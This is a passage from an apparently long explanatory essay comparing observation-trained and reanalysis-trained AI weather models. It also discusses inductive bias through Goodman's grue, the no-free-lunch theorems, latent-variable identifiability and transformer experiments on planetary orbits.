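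In January 2026, *AI-DOP*, by Boucher, Alexe and colleagues, compared GraphDOP with ECMWF's physics model at the same resolution, using root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared error). For temperature at two metres in the northern hemisphere outside the tropics, GraphDOP's error started at 1.8 K and the physics model's at 2.4 K. GraphDOP's error stayed lower until about day four, when the two converged. For wind at ten metres, its error stayed lower for all ten days.

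Higher up, GraphDOP and the physics model were about equal for the first 24 to 36 hours. After that the physics model did better, most clearly for winds near the height where airliners fly and for the pressure patterns that steer weather systems. These scores cover only June 2022. GraphDOP's errors were larger in winter, which Boucher and colleagues attribute partly to harder conditions and partly to a lack of observations of things like snow.

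Learning from observations seems to help most where the theory is roughest. Physics models solve well-tested equations for the flow of air, but use simplified formulas for the exchange of heat between air, soil and plants. ECMWF's model estimates two-metre temperature indirectly, as a weighted average of the temperatures of the ground and the model's lowest layer of air.

Part of the gap may come from a difference in the data used, though. GraphDOP used two-metre temperature readings from stations, which ECMWF began to assimilate in its operational forecasts only in November 2024. ECMWF's short-range temperature forecasts then improved significantly. Statistical correction after the forecast can also reduce the physics model's error at stations by 10 to 15 per cent. That would lower the error from 2.4 K to between 2.0 and 2.2 K, which narrows the initial gap but doesn't close it.

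OCELOT, a research prototype from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), has been less successful so far. In *OCELOT*, Gholoubi, McLaren and colleagues (2026) trained it on observations from 2015 to 2023 and tested it on 2025. Its error in temperature two metres above the ground rose from about 3.2 K three hours ahead to 3.6 K twelve hours ahead. It did much better than assuming no change, which gave an error of more than 6 K at twelve hours, but worse than NOAA's operational physics model. OCELOT is a much smaller network than GraphDOP, with 192 numbers at each grid point instead of 1,024, so its results don't show how well the approach can work.

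The best results against operational models come from ObsCast, a regional system that Microsoft built for the United States and Europe. *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* (Zhao, Xiang and colleagues, May 2026) describes its two networks. The first learns to fill in a map from scattered stations, satellite images and radar, and the second learns to forecast those maps. ObsCast therefore produces its own analysis without equations of motion.

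In most cases, ObsCast predicted near-surface weather better than the operational physics models for up to 18 hours ahead. The exceptions were mainly temperature forecasts at the longest range. When checked against measurements from US stations, NOAA's regional model was slightly better after 14 hours. ObsCast was also noticeably worse at longer range along the northern edge of the United States, where weather arrives from Canada and a regional system has less information about it.

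This success depended on unusually good coverage. The number of American stations reporting temperature rose from about 16,000 to 23,000 during the period the data cover. Europe had only about 500 stations reporting rain in the early years. Zhao and colleagues think this helps explain why ObsCast's lead there was briefest for heavier rain. Few parts of the world have a network dense enough to repeat the experiment.

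### What GraphDOP represents internally

If GraphDOP has learned the structure of the atmosphere on its own, there should be signs of it in the network's *latent representation*, the internal variables in which a trained model encodes its inputs. In GraphDOP these are 1,024 numbers at each of about 40,000 grid points, and nobody assigned them meanings. In *Learning from nature*, Lean, Alexe and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence that these numbers describe the weather rather than the separate characteristics of each instrument.

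They began with clouds, which an infrared sensor records as cold patches, a visible-light camera as bright ones, and a weather station as a fraction of the sky. GraphDOP's forecasts for all three showed clouds of the same shape in the same places. It gave detailed station-style cloud fractions even for the South Pacific, where stations rarely report any. It also predicted visible-light images of regions that had been dark throughout the input period, so the information about their clouds must have come from other sensors.

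Other tests examined whether GraphDOP separates the weather from the way a satellite views it. A microwave sounder scans from side to side, and towards the edges it looks through more air, which can change its reading by about 10 K. GraphDOP reproduced this effect. When Lean and colleagues set every viewing angle to straight down, the effect vanished from the forecast and the warm and cold air masses became visible. GraphDOP also predicted the bright stripes that sunlight makes on the sea in satellite images, but its station forecasts did not show them as cloud.

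One test used a separate version of GraphDOP that received data from only one kind of instrument, an infrared imager on the Meteosat satellites. The imager doesn't measure surface air pressure, but this version still placed a deep low-pressure system south of Iceland quite accurately, with warm and cold air wrapped around it and a realistic jet stream above.

However, this version was limited to one instrument only in its inputs. During training, it also had to predict readings from weather stations, ships, buoys and balloons all over the world. It could connect cloud patterns with pressure because it had been trained to match readings from thousands of barometers. Somebody had already decided that pressure was worth measuring, much as Galileo, in Kuhn's account, had decided to time a pendulum.

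In the same run, the forecasts relaxed towards seasonal averages on the side of the Earth that Meteosat can't see, and the deep lows of the North Pacific were missing. The forecasts had some skill a little to the east of the satellite's view, presumably because weather there had recently moved out of it. The network could use indirect traces of a storm but, as the data processing inequality would suggest, couldn't recover one that had left no trace in its inputs.

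Laloyaux, Alexe and colleagues (2025), in *Using Data Assimilation Tools to Dissect GraphDOP*, examined which observations a forecast depends on. They calculated

*J*ᵢⱼ = ∂*f*ᵢ/∂*x*ⱼ,

the change in forecast *f*ᵢ for a small change in observation *x*ⱼ. They applied this to a storm that hit Ireland in November 2022. A forecast of Irish air pressure made one day ahead depended mostly on water-vapour signals slightly to the west, where the storm then was. Forecasts made two and three days ahead depended on signals further west, around the low-pressure systems of the time. Laloyaux and colleagues take this as a sign that GraphDOP tracks storms, though they admit that their reading of the mechanism is partly speculation.

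GraphDOP learned to forecast the satellite signal of sea ice without any sea-ice labels in its training. *Learning Coupled Earth System Dynamics with GraphDOP* (2025) describes a period of rapid freezing in the Arctic in October 2022. Ice gives off more microwave radiation than open water at the frequency concerned, so it appears warmer in satellite measurements. GraphDOP predicted the spread of this signal fairly well ten days ahead, despite clear errors in the Kara Sea and Baffin Bay. But it can't predict how much of the sea is frozen, because, as Alexe and colleagues note, it can predict only quantities for which it has observations, and these didn't include sea-ice concentration.

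Together, these results are good evidence that GraphDOP does more than extrapolate each instrument's readings. They are weaker evidence that it is free of human concepts, because the tests covered only things meteorologists already knew about: clouds, jet streams, storms and ice. If some of the 1,024 numbers described an unnamed feature of the atmosphere, these tests would not have revealed it. Tests on one model also can't show whether other models would learn the same representation.

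### Combining the two kinds of data

Several recent systems use both reanalyses and observations. FuXiWeather2, from a Chinese team, runs without any outside analysis once it has been trained, but its training target has two parts. For surface variables, the quantity that training reduces is roughly

*L* = mean over the grid of |*x* − ERA5| + 0.2 × mean over stations of |*x* − station reading|.

The station average has a weight of only 0.2, but it covers far fewer points than the ERA5 average. The grid has about a million cells. If 10,000 stations report, each station reading has a weight of 0.2/10,000, about twenty times the weight of ERA5's value in a single cell. The measurement therefore dominates wherever there is a station, and ERA5 is the only target everywhere else. Xu and colleagues keep ERA5 because it is complete and obeys basic physical relationships, such as the balance between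 air pressure and the weight of the air above.

FuXiWeather2's bias in two-metre temperature was much smaller than that of ECMWF's or NOAA's physics models. Xu and colleagues also tested its analyses against data that none of the systems had used, from a commercial satellite company that infers the state of the air from how it bends radio signals. Although FuXiWeather2 learned partly from ERA5, it matched these data more closely than ERA5 did through most of the lower atmosphere.

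But some of FuXiWeather2's training "observations" were simulated. Three of its data sources were too new or too patchy to provide a long record, so the team used ERA5 and physical formulas to estimate what the instruments would have recorded in earlier years. A user who saw only the list of instruments would take the simulated data for measurements.

*WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, September 2026) describes Google's forecasting model of the same name, which is already running operationally. The model's predecessor took analyses as input and was trained mainly on them, along with records of tropical cyclones. WeatherNext 3 still takes two analyses as input, but it also takes the twelve most recent hourly satellite images and is trained to predict weather-station readings. At stations excluded from training, its short-range temperature forecasts had up to 30 per cent less error,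 by a standard measure, than its predecessor's and up to 40 per cent less than ECMWF's physics-based forecasts.

Rasp and colleagues changed several things at once, including the size of the network and the resolution, so we can't attribute all of the improvement to observations. WeatherNext 3 allows a more informative comparison because it has separate outputs for the analysis and for station readings, both drawing on the same inputs and shared network. The station output was substantially more accurate at the held-out stations. It receives extra local detail, such as a site's exact elevation, but the team had also adjusted the analysis-based temperatures for elevation. This is probably the best evidence so far that using an analysis as the training target reduces accuracy near the ground.

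Training on station data caused a different problem in regions with few stations. Most of the data came from airports and from dense networks in Europe and North America, and the forecasts developed strong biases in the Andes, the Himalayas and some high-latitude seas. For each hour of training data, the team picked 2,000 random locations and filled them with values from ERA5 or ECMWF's forecasts. These "pseudo-stations" greatly reduced the biases without making forecasts worse at the held-out stations.

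The repair is sensible, but it brings the physics model back in the places where it can't be checked against measurements. The held-out stations are a random sample of real stations, so most are also in well-observed regions and provide little evidence about whether the values supplied for the Andes are right.

### What people still decide when there is no reanalysis

Lean and colleagues say GraphDOP was trained "solely on meteorological observations, using no prior knowledge". Such data still contain a good deal of human framing, even without a reanalysis.

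| What enters the data | Example | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated channels | Radiation converted into a "brightness temperature" | Theory in the numbers |
| Choice of channels | 17 of the 8,461 on one infrared instrument | Omission |
| Quality flags and plausibility limits | Discarding readings outside 50–350 K | Omission |
| Viewing angles | Supplied with each satellite reading | Theory about the instrument |
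| Station locations | Many on land, few at sea | Omission |
| Chosen variables | Pressure, humidity, cloud fraction | Categories |
| Derived products | Winds calculated from moving clouds | Theory in the numbers |

Some of these choices are harmless for this purpose. A brightness temperature is the temperature at which an ideal radiator would give off the radiation that the instrument received. It relies on the physics of radiation but not on any theory of how storms move, so learning about storms from it isn't circular in the way the planetary orbits case was. Viewing angles are similar, because they describe how the instrument was pointing and the network still has to learn what effect that has.

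Plausibility limits are more of a concern, as they were with the ozone hole. FuXiWeather2 discards satellite readings outside 50 to 350 K, a range that almost no real reading should fall outside, but it also discards those more than six standard deviations from the average for their latitude zone. OCELOT rejects surface reports in which the dew point, the temperature at which moisture starts to condense, is higher than the air temperature. In fog the two are equal, so small random errors will make the reported dew point higher about half the time. A strict version of the rule would discard those reports and keep the ones with the opposite error, which would make fog look slightly drier than it is.

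The first version of GraphDOP depended on theory more directly. For some station and balloon data, Alexe and colleagues discarded readings that were too far from ERA5's short forecasts. They set a loose limit to catch gross errors, acknowledged that the check made the dataset partly dependent on the reanalysis, and expected to remove it later. Until then, the check could discard an extreme but genuine reading because a physics model had not predicted it.

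Some human perception also remains in the data. Observers at staffed weather stations estimate by eye how much of the sky is cloudy, and GraphDOP learns to predict these estimates along with other readings.

*Atmospheric motion vectors* are the clearest exception to "no prior knowledge". Software tracks a cloud or a patch of moisture through successive satellite images and calculates a wind from its movement. That wind is of little use without a height, which the images don't directly show. Alexe and colleagues left these winds out of the first GraphDOP because the height typically depends on a weather model's forecast.

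One common way to find a cloud's height is to match the temperature of its top to a forecast of how air temperature changes with height. Suppose the cloud top is at 250 K, and the forecast has 285 K at the ground and cools by 6.5 K per kilometre. The cloud top is then at (285 − 250)/6.5, or about 5.4 kilometres. If the forecast is 2 K too warm throughout, the answer becomes 5.7 kilometres. The wind measurement may be correct, but the model's bias puts it about 300 metres too high in the record.

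Lean and colleagues nevertheless included atmospheric motion vectors in the version of GraphDOP that they described as having no prior knowledge. The vectors were also among the training targets in the run with one infrared instrument, so part of what that version learned about high-altitude winds probably depended on heights from a physics model. The sea ice study also used the vectors.

The claim is therefore false if taken literally, but a narrower version is mostly right. People chose and defined the variables, but GraphDOP had to find most of the connections between them. Lean and colleagues explain elsewhere in their paper that the network learns the relationships between variables from observations instead of from the output of numerical models. Nobody gave it the equations of motion or a rule connecting pressure with wind, and its data did not contain them, apart from products such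 as the motion vectors.

### Why the scores don't settle the matter

An ideal experiment would change only whether theory had been built into the data, but the existing comparisons change much else. The published GraphDOP scores compare it with ECMWF's physics model, not with AIFS, the similar network trained on ERA5. They therefore compare a network with a set of equations as well as observations with a reanalysis.

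The two kinds of data also differ in coverage and quantity. ERA5 has a value for every grid point and hour, while observations are irregular and change as satellites come and go. The first GraphDOP learned from 18 years of data, whereas most models trained on reanalyses use about 40. GraphDOP also starts each forecast from only 12 hours of observations, while an analysis carries forward information from earlier cycles through its background, so a storm observed two days ago can still influence it. The physics model's lead at high altitude might come from this earlier information rather than from better theory, and Alexe and colleagues expect longer input periods to help GraphDOP.

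Gupta and colleagues found that small changes in the scoring method can also shift a system's apparent skill by 12 to 24 hours of forecast range, and they equate 24 hours with about a decade of traditional progress. One such change is checking forecasts against different reference data. Alexe and colleagues found that GraphDOP's errors in two-metre temperature were much lower when checked against station readings than against ERA5. GraphDOP may have corrected ERA5's biases, or it may have learned the peculiarities of the stations it trained on.

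Stations held out of training help separate these possibilities. ObsCast's maps had 11.2 per cent less temperature error than NOAA's analysis at the American stations used in training, and 5.9 per cent less at the held-out stations. Much of the advantage was real, but some of it may have come from training on those stations. Boucher and colleagues don't report a similar check for GraphDOP's scores.

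Gholoubi and colleagues say a fair comparison between OCELOT and GraphDOP would require the same archive, types of observation, forecast periods and scoring. A test of built-in theory would need one more step. Researchers could take ERA5's values at only the times and places where real instruments reported, and calculate from them what each instrument should have recorded. They could then train one copy of a network on those calculated readings and another on the actual readings, so that both had the same coverage and amount of data. To judge between the two copies, they could check each against readings from instruments left out of both ERA5 and the training.

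## The assumptions a learning algorithm adds

Even if every instrument worked perfectly, covered the whole planet and needed no physics model to fill its gaps, a learning algorithm would still have to go beyond the record, because a forecast concerns weather that nobody has measured yet. It would also have to encode the readings in internal variables, and many different sets of variables can carry the same information. The algorithm's inductive bias settles what the data leave open in both cases, so human ideas might enter there even if they had stayed out of the data.

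### Green and grue

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman devised the best-known example of data that support two incompatible predictions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* presents it through a gemologist whose notebook lists many emeralds, all green and all examined before some time *t*. Goodman coined the word *grue* for anything that is examined before *t* and is green, or is not examined before *t* and is blue. Every emerald in the notebook is therefore grue as well as green. The notebook fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the first hypothesis predicts that an emerald first examined after *t* will be green, and the second predicts that it will be blue.

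Goodman argued that "grue" isn't a rigged word just because its definition mentions a date. He introduced a companion word, *bleen*, for things that are blue if examined before *t* and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green", as "grue if examined before *t*, and bleen otherwise". Each pair of words can be defined from the other in the same way, so grammar and meaning can't show which pair to use. Goodman's answer was that people prefer "green" because they have used it in many more past predictions. A machine without those human habits would need some other reason to prefer it.

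The philosopher Richard Swinburne observed that a person can tell that something is green without knowing the date, but can't tell that it is "grue" (green if first observed before a certain date, and otherwise blue). A spectrometer likewise needs no clock to register green light, and a learner that received only undated spectra couldn't form the grue hypothesis. But scientific archives include dates for good reasons. Without them, a learner couldn't notice that an engineer had replaced a sensor or that the climate had warmed. Once an archive includes dates, infinitely many rules fit all its data but change the day after it ends.

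### What the no-free-lunch theorems assume

In the 1990s the computer scientists David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved the *no-free-lunch theorems*, which seem to make the problem much worse. People often summarise them as the claim that all learning algorithms are equally good.

*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) explains the theorems with an example about oatmeal. Each morning for three days, an algorithm predicts whether the oatmeal will be tasty (T) or not (N), using only the results from earlier days. Two algorithms both predict T on the first day. After that, "Same" predicts the same result as the day before, and "Opposite" predicts the other result.

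| What happens | Errors by "Same" | Errors by "Opposite" |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | 2 |
| TTN | 1 | 1 |
| TNT | 2 | 0 |
| TNN | 1 | 1 |
| NTT | 2 | 2 |
| NTN | 3 | 1 |
| NNT | 2 | 2 |
| NNN | 1 | 3 |
| **Total** | **12** | **12** |

Each of the two algorithms makes no mistakes in one of the eight histories, one mistake in three of them, two mistakes in another three, and a mistake every day in the last. The same is true of all 128 possible algorithms for this problem. If the eight histories are equally likely, every algorithm is wrong half the time on average.

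The version for classification is similar. Take a finite set of possible cases, each with one of two labels, and a training sample *S* that leaves out at least one case. Let *f* be the true labelling, drawn from the uniform distribution *U*, which makes every possible labelling equally likely. Then for every learning algorithm *A*,

E over *f* ~ *U* [error of *A*(*S*) on cases outside *S*] = 1/2,

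where *A*(*S*) is the classifier that the algorithm produces from the labelled sample and E stands for the average.

The result depends entirely on that average. If all labellings are equally likely, each unseen label is a fair coin toss whatever the labels seen so far, so no algorithm can learn anything and all do equally badly. If instead the first day is a toss-up but each later day has an 80 per cent chance of repeating the one before, "Same" has an expected error rate of (0.5 + 0.2 + 0.2)/3 = 0.3, and "Opposite" has one of (0.5 + 0.8 + 0.8)/3 = 0.7.

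Wolpert's theorems describe how algorithms perform on average over all conceivable problems, and physicists don't work on a random sample of those. He never claimed that algorithms perform equally well in practice. He argued that anyone who prefers one algorithm has to justify the belief that the world suits it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert has to justify his uniform average just as much, and that he hasn't. They also doubt that it makes sense to assign probabilities to possible worlds at all.

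A weaker result, which doesn't rely on averaging, is that for every algorithm that uses only data, there is a situation in which it does badly and another algorithm does well. No learner is universal, so every learner has an inductive bias. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) concludes that theory can justify a method relative to a chosen class of hypotheses, but can't justify the class itself absolutely. This means a machine can't take its concepts from measurements alone. But the result doesn't show that the bias has to be about specific things such as planets or storms, or that it has to come from a person.

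### How far a taste for simplicity goes

A single broad bias, a preference for simplicity, may suit many learning problems. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, measure the simplicity of data by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces them in a fixed programming language. Almost all possible data are complex by this measure. At most a fraction 2^(1−*k*) of *n*-bit strings have a program at least *k* bits shorter than the string itself, which is about one in 500 for *k* = 10. A uniform average over all datasets is therefore mostly an average over noise, whereas real datasets tend to compress well.

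Goldblum and colleagues found that neural networks are biased towards simple patterns too, even outside the subjects they were designed for. They rearranged tables of data, such as airline delays, into small images and gave them to image-recognition networks. The networks still favoured the correct labels over random ones, although the tables had no spatial structure. Untrained language models with random starting values also favoured simple number sequences. So the bias doesn't come only from human writing, though people did design the networks.

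Goodman's problem also arises here, in a milder form, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. In a language whose basic operations are "grue" and "bleen", the program for "green" is longer than the program for "grue". A translator between two languages has a fixed length, so the choice of language can change a complexity score only by a limited amount. That amount hardly matters for a large dataset with a lot of structure, but it could determine which of two short rules, such as "green" and "grue", is preferred when both fit the same dataset.

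### Hidden variables that data can't identify

Examining an emerald after *t* would distinguish green from grue, but a model's latent representation can be ambiguous in a way that more observations of the same kind would not resolve.

Suppose that two hidden variables, *z*₁ and *z*₂, lie behind a set of readings **x** = *f*(**z**). They are independent standard Gaussians, meaning that each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Their joint probability density is

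*p*(**z**) = (1/2π) exp(−(*z*₁² + *z*₂²)/2),

which depends only on the distance of **z** from the origin. A rotation *R* changes neither distances nor areas, so *R***z** has the same density, and its two components are also independent standard Gaussians. Now define new variables **z**′ = *R***z** and a new function *f*′(**u**) = *f*(*R*⁻¹**u**). Then

*f*′(**z**′) = *f*(*R*⁻¹*R***z**) = *f*(**z**) = **x**.

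The new variables and the new function produce exactly the same data as the old ones. This is true for infinitely many rotations whenever there are two or more variables, so it's impossible to tell from the data which variables are the "real" ones. Statisticians say that such variables are not *identifiable*.

To give the symbols a meaning, imagine a climate in which *z*₁ is temperature and *z*₂ is humidity, each measured from its average. A rotation by 45 degrees gives

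*z*₁′ = (*z*₁ − *z*₂)/√2 and *z*₂′ = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)/√2.

One of these variables runs from cool and damp to warm and dry, and the other from cool and dry to warm and damp. A model that used them would forecast every reading as accurately as one that used temperature and humidity.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that the problem extends beyond Gaussians. A *disentangled* representation is one in which each internal variable follows a single real factor. For any set of two or more independent variables with a probability density, there are infinitely many alternative sets with the same distribution in which every new variable depends on every old one. One can build such a set by stretching each variable's scale until it is Gaussian, rotating, and then undoing the stretching. *A Commentary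 on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that the result holds even with infinite data, so collecting more doesn't help.

They then trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods and seven sets of images whose true factors they knew. The random starting values and the settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method. They found no way to tell which models had separated the factors without checking against the true ones, so someone who wanted a disentangled model would have had to know the factors already.

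The theorem covers arbitrary functions, but those that occur in practice may be simpler. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) explain in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* that non-Gaussian hidden variables can be identified when the readings are weighted sums of them. For example, if *z*₁ and *z*₂ are independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1, their values fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees makes a diamond, in which one variable must be near zero when the other is large. The rotated variables are no longer independent, so a learning algorithm that looks for independence can reject them.

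With curved functions this remedy fails too. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed in 1999 that from any two variables one can construct a third that is independent of the first, a result that *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) describes as leading to an absurd case. Take people's height and weight. Each person's weight percentile among people of the same height is independent of height, so height looks like one of the independent hidden factors. But the same trick works with the roles reversed, and then weight looks like one. (ICA stands for independent component analysis, the search for such factors.)

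### What makes the variables identifiable again

Researchers can remove the ambiguity by adding information or assumptions. One option is to use data from several environments. Suppose a second climate has a temperature variance of 4 while the humidity variance stays at 1. The covariance of the rotated variables, which measures how far they vary together, is

(variance of *z*₁ − variance of *z*₂)/2.

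This is 0 in the first climate and 1.5 in the second. A learner that assumes the real variables are independent in both climates can reject the rotated pair. The same test excludes every rotation except those by multiples of 90 degrees, which only swap the variables or reverse their signs. Under suitable conditions, *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* extends the idea to curved functions by using an additional observed variable, such as a class label. Archives of instrument data often record a season, a place or an instrument type, which might serve as that variable.

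An intervention can help in a similar way. Heating the air without changing its moisture alters only *z*₁, but it alters both *z*₁′ and *z*₂′. To tell the two sets of variables apart this way, the learner needs to assume that the heater acts on only one real variable.

Another option is *sparsity*, a preference for descriptions with few connections. If the instruments are a thermometer and a humidity sensor, each depends on only one of the original variables but on both of the rotated ones, so sparsity favours temperature and humidity. If engineers had instead built one sensor for *z*₁ − *z*₂ and another for *z*₁ + *z*₂, sparsity would favour the rotated pair. Sparsity is a general assumption, but here it leads the model to adopt the quantities the engineers chose to measure.

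In *Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning*, Li, Gu and Wu (2024) simulated the directions of the Sun and Mars as seen from Earth, once a week over the lifetime of Copernicus, and trained a network to predict them. The network needed two internal variables, both mixtures of the angles of Earth and Mars in their orbits around the Sun. It had been given only Earth-centred directions, so it wasn't limited to the frame in which people recorded the data. However, it did not separate the two angles. The simulated planets moved at constant speed, so a mixture of their angles also changed at a constant rate, and separating them would not have improved the predictions.

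They got a similar result for an object moving under gravity. From its distance *r* at 100 successive moments, the network found two variables of the form

*h* = *a r* + *b* (d*r*/d*t*) + *c*,

which mix distance with velocity. When Li and colleagues added the assumption that the equations of motion are second-order, so that the law gives an acceleration, the network found distance and velocity separately. The same assumption worked for a quantum wave but not for a harder example with four variables.

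### Accurate orbits and nonsensical forces

Lemos and colleagues built much of mechanics into the network they used to recover Newton's law from planetary orbits. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tried a *transformer*, the general-purpose design behind most language models, without building in any of that mechanics.

They simulated 10 million solar systems whose planets obeyed Newton's laws, leaving out the planets' weak pull on one another. They sorted each coordinate into one of 7,000 bins and treated the bins as *tokens*, the word-like units that a language model processes. A transformer with 109 million adjustable numbers then learned from 20 billion tokens to predict where each planet would go next. On new solar systems, its R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for, was above 0.9999.

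But a good forecaster need not have any notion of force. To find out what the network had learned, Vafa and colleagues devised an *inductive bias probe*. Its starting point is the lesson of the no-free-lunch theorems that a learner shows its bias in how it extrapolates from a few examples. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a candidate *world model*, which assigns a state to every input. For planets, the state consists of masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
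2. Make many small artificial datasets in which the right answer depends only on the state.
3. Train a copy of the network a little further on each dataset, which engineers call *fine-tuning*.
4. Compare the copies' answers on new inputs. If the network organises its inputs by state, two inputs in the same state should get the same answer from each copy, and inputs in different states should often get different ones.

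A walker on a line of five positions is a simpler example. The moves "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" lead to the same state, one step from the start. Vafa and colleagues scored several kinds of network on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. The transformer scored 0.48 for treating sequences that lead to the same state alike and 0.68 for telling different states apart. An LSTM, an older design that updates a running memory after every step, scored 0.78 and 0.92. Both always predicted legal moves, and both had learned from the same kind of sequences, so the difference in their scores came from the learner and not from the data.

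The transformer did poorly on the orbits. After fine-tuning on 100 artificial datasets, it often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones. Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned it to predict gravitational force. Given 1 per cent of the true forces in our solar system, it predicted the rest badly. They then fine-tuned it on 10,000 solar systems and used symbolic regression on five separate samples to look for the formula behind its answers. They got five different formulas, none close to Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), where *m*₁ is a mass, so it did not depend on distance. Symbolic regression found the correct law every time for a comparison model that received the true states.

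The force test was harder than it needed to be. The force between a planet and its sun depends on the planet's mass, but that mass affects only the motion of other bodies the planet pulls on. The planets in these simulations didn't pull on one another, so no network could have worked out their masses from the positions. The comparison model was given the masses. Accelerations would have been a fairer target. Still, the missing masses can't fully explain the result, because the data included distances and three of the five formulas leave distance out.

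An experiment with the board game Othello suggests what such networks learn instead. Vafa and colleagues took a network trained on lists of moves and fine-tuned it to draw the board. It often got the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the right one. The network had kept only what it needed for its original task.

### Three general assumptions

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, February 2026) traced part of the transformer's failure to the bins. The network begins with a random list of numbers for each bin, so neighbouring positions start out no more alike than distant ones, and it has to learn from examples which bins are adjacent. Even after 20 billion tokens it had learned this only roughly. The best simple readout of a bin's true coordinate from the network's numbers had an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as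 four blurred clouds. A network with such a poor map can't calculate distances well, let alone forces that depend on them.

Finer bins make the map worse unless the data grow as well. In a test with sine waves, Liu and colleagues found that the map's error followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 *V*^1.33/*D*^1.15,

where *V* is the number of bins and *D* the number of training tokens. Doubling the number of bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good.

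They first replaced the bins with coordinates given as continuous numbers, which makes nearby positions similar from the start. With continuous coordinates, however, small errors built up when the network used its own predictions as inputs for later ones, until the planet fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. They then added random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to recover from slightly wrong inputs. With a suitable amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better predictions than bins for every size of training set.

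The network now predicted well but still didn't represent forces precisely. For their last change, Liu and colleagues shortened its *attention window*, the number of past positions it can use. They looked for *linear* traces of physical quantities, which are weighted sums of the network's internal numbers that match those quantities.

| | 100 past positions | 2 past positions |
|---|---|---|
| R² for force | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |
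| R² for the shape of the ellipse | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| Error in long predictions | Lower | Higher |

With a long window, the network fits an ellipse to the past positions and continues the curve, much as Kepler described orbits as ellipses. With a window of two positions, it represents the force at each moment, as Newton did.

A short calculation shows why two positions have this effect. For a small time step Δ*t*, the next position is approximately

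**r**(*t* + Δ*t*) ≈ 2**r**(*t*) − **r**(*t* − Δ*t*) + **a** Δ*t*²,

where **a** is the acceleration. The first two terms carry the planet on in a straight line at its present speed, and the last bends its path. Take a circular orbit of radius 1 in units where the true acceleration is also 1, and use the time step of 0.2 from the study. Subtracting the straight-line guess from the actual next position and dividing by 0.2² gives 0.997. A network that can use only two positions has to compute something very close to the acceleration in order to predict well. Finding force inside it is therefore less surprising than it first sounds.

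Liu and colleagues also set an easier problem than Vafa and colleagues did. Their simulations each had one planet and a sun fixed at the origin. The sun always had the same mass, so the network never had to infer it. Both teams used simulated orbits sampled at regular intervals, so neither study shows what a transformer would learn from the angles and radio signals that astronomers record.

### Whether people have to supply the physics

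Vafa and colleagues regard domain-specific assumptions, such as the laws of motion that Lemos and colleagues built in, as a promising way to improve these models. But Liu and colleagues think a few general assumptions are enough, namely that nearby positions are similar, that inputs may be slightly wrong, and that the immediate future depends on the immediate past. These assumptions don't involve gravity and apply to many things besides planets.

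The evidence favours the second view, but the choice of a short window still relied on some knowledge of physics. Liu and colleagues tried a window of exactly two because they knew that Newton's law is second-order, though this is much less than knowing the law of gravity.

A learner might find such assumptions itself by trying many designs and keeping the one that predicts best on data held back from training. Goldblum and colleagues found that selecting among many algorithms this way causes little overfitting. This method would have found two of the three changes, continuous coordinates and noisy training, because together they lowered the error. But the long window predicted better than the short one, so a search that scored only predictions of ordinary orbits would have kept the long window and the ellipses that came with it.

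The result of a search also depends on which options people include. Vafa and colleagues tried continuous coordinates and rejected them because binned coordinates worked better. Liu and colleagues reversed that result by adding noise. Binning is a fairly clear case of human framing, since it treats a position in space as though it were a word. This convention from language modelling interfered with learning from measurements that contained no language.

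Different data could make the search favour the short window. Suppose some planets received a sudden push halfway through the record. Two positions recorded after the push would be enough to predict the next one, because the planet would still accelerate by the same law. An ellipse fitted to 100 positions would mix the old orbit with the new one, and would keep making errors until the old positions had left the window or the network had learned to ignore them. The learner would not need to be told about Newton, but the record would have to contain pushes, just as separating temperature from humidity required a second climate or a heater.

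An assumption that a person writes into an algorithm can restrict the model without restricting it to anything peculiarly human. Sterkenburg, in *Values in Machine Learning*, distinguishes assumptions that express beliefs about the subject from choices made for practical reasons, such as saving computation, and notes that real algorithms contain both. The assumption that motion is smooth is a belief about the subject. Planets moved smoothly before there were people, and a designer who assumed otherwise would get worse predictions. An assumption is more dangerous if it is false and none of the available data can expose it.

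Whether the ellipse-fitting network failed at anything is also debatable. In both sets of simulations, every bound planet followed an exact ellipse, so using Kepler's description did not make the predictions less accurate. A planet's position and velocity around a known sun determine both its ellipse and the force on it, and a physicist can translate between the two descriptions. Insisting on forces for this task would be a bit like insisting on temperature and humidity over their rotated equivalents.

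The choice matters when the task changes. The transformer that predicted orbits almost perfectly was a poor starting point for predicting forces. In Othello, networks with better scores on the inductive bias probe also did better on new tasks that depended on the board, such as determining which player had more pieces. Liu and colleagues expect a force-based model to work better than an ellipse-based one in situations unlike its training data, but they did not test this.

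Performance on new tasks is therefore a better standard than resemblance to Newton, and a fairer test of a model with unfamiliar concepts. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can find only quantities that someone already knows to look for. A network that had learned a third description of the orbits might score badly for both ellipses and forces, yet still predict correctly how a planet moves after a push.

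## The dispute over whether machine learning is free of theory

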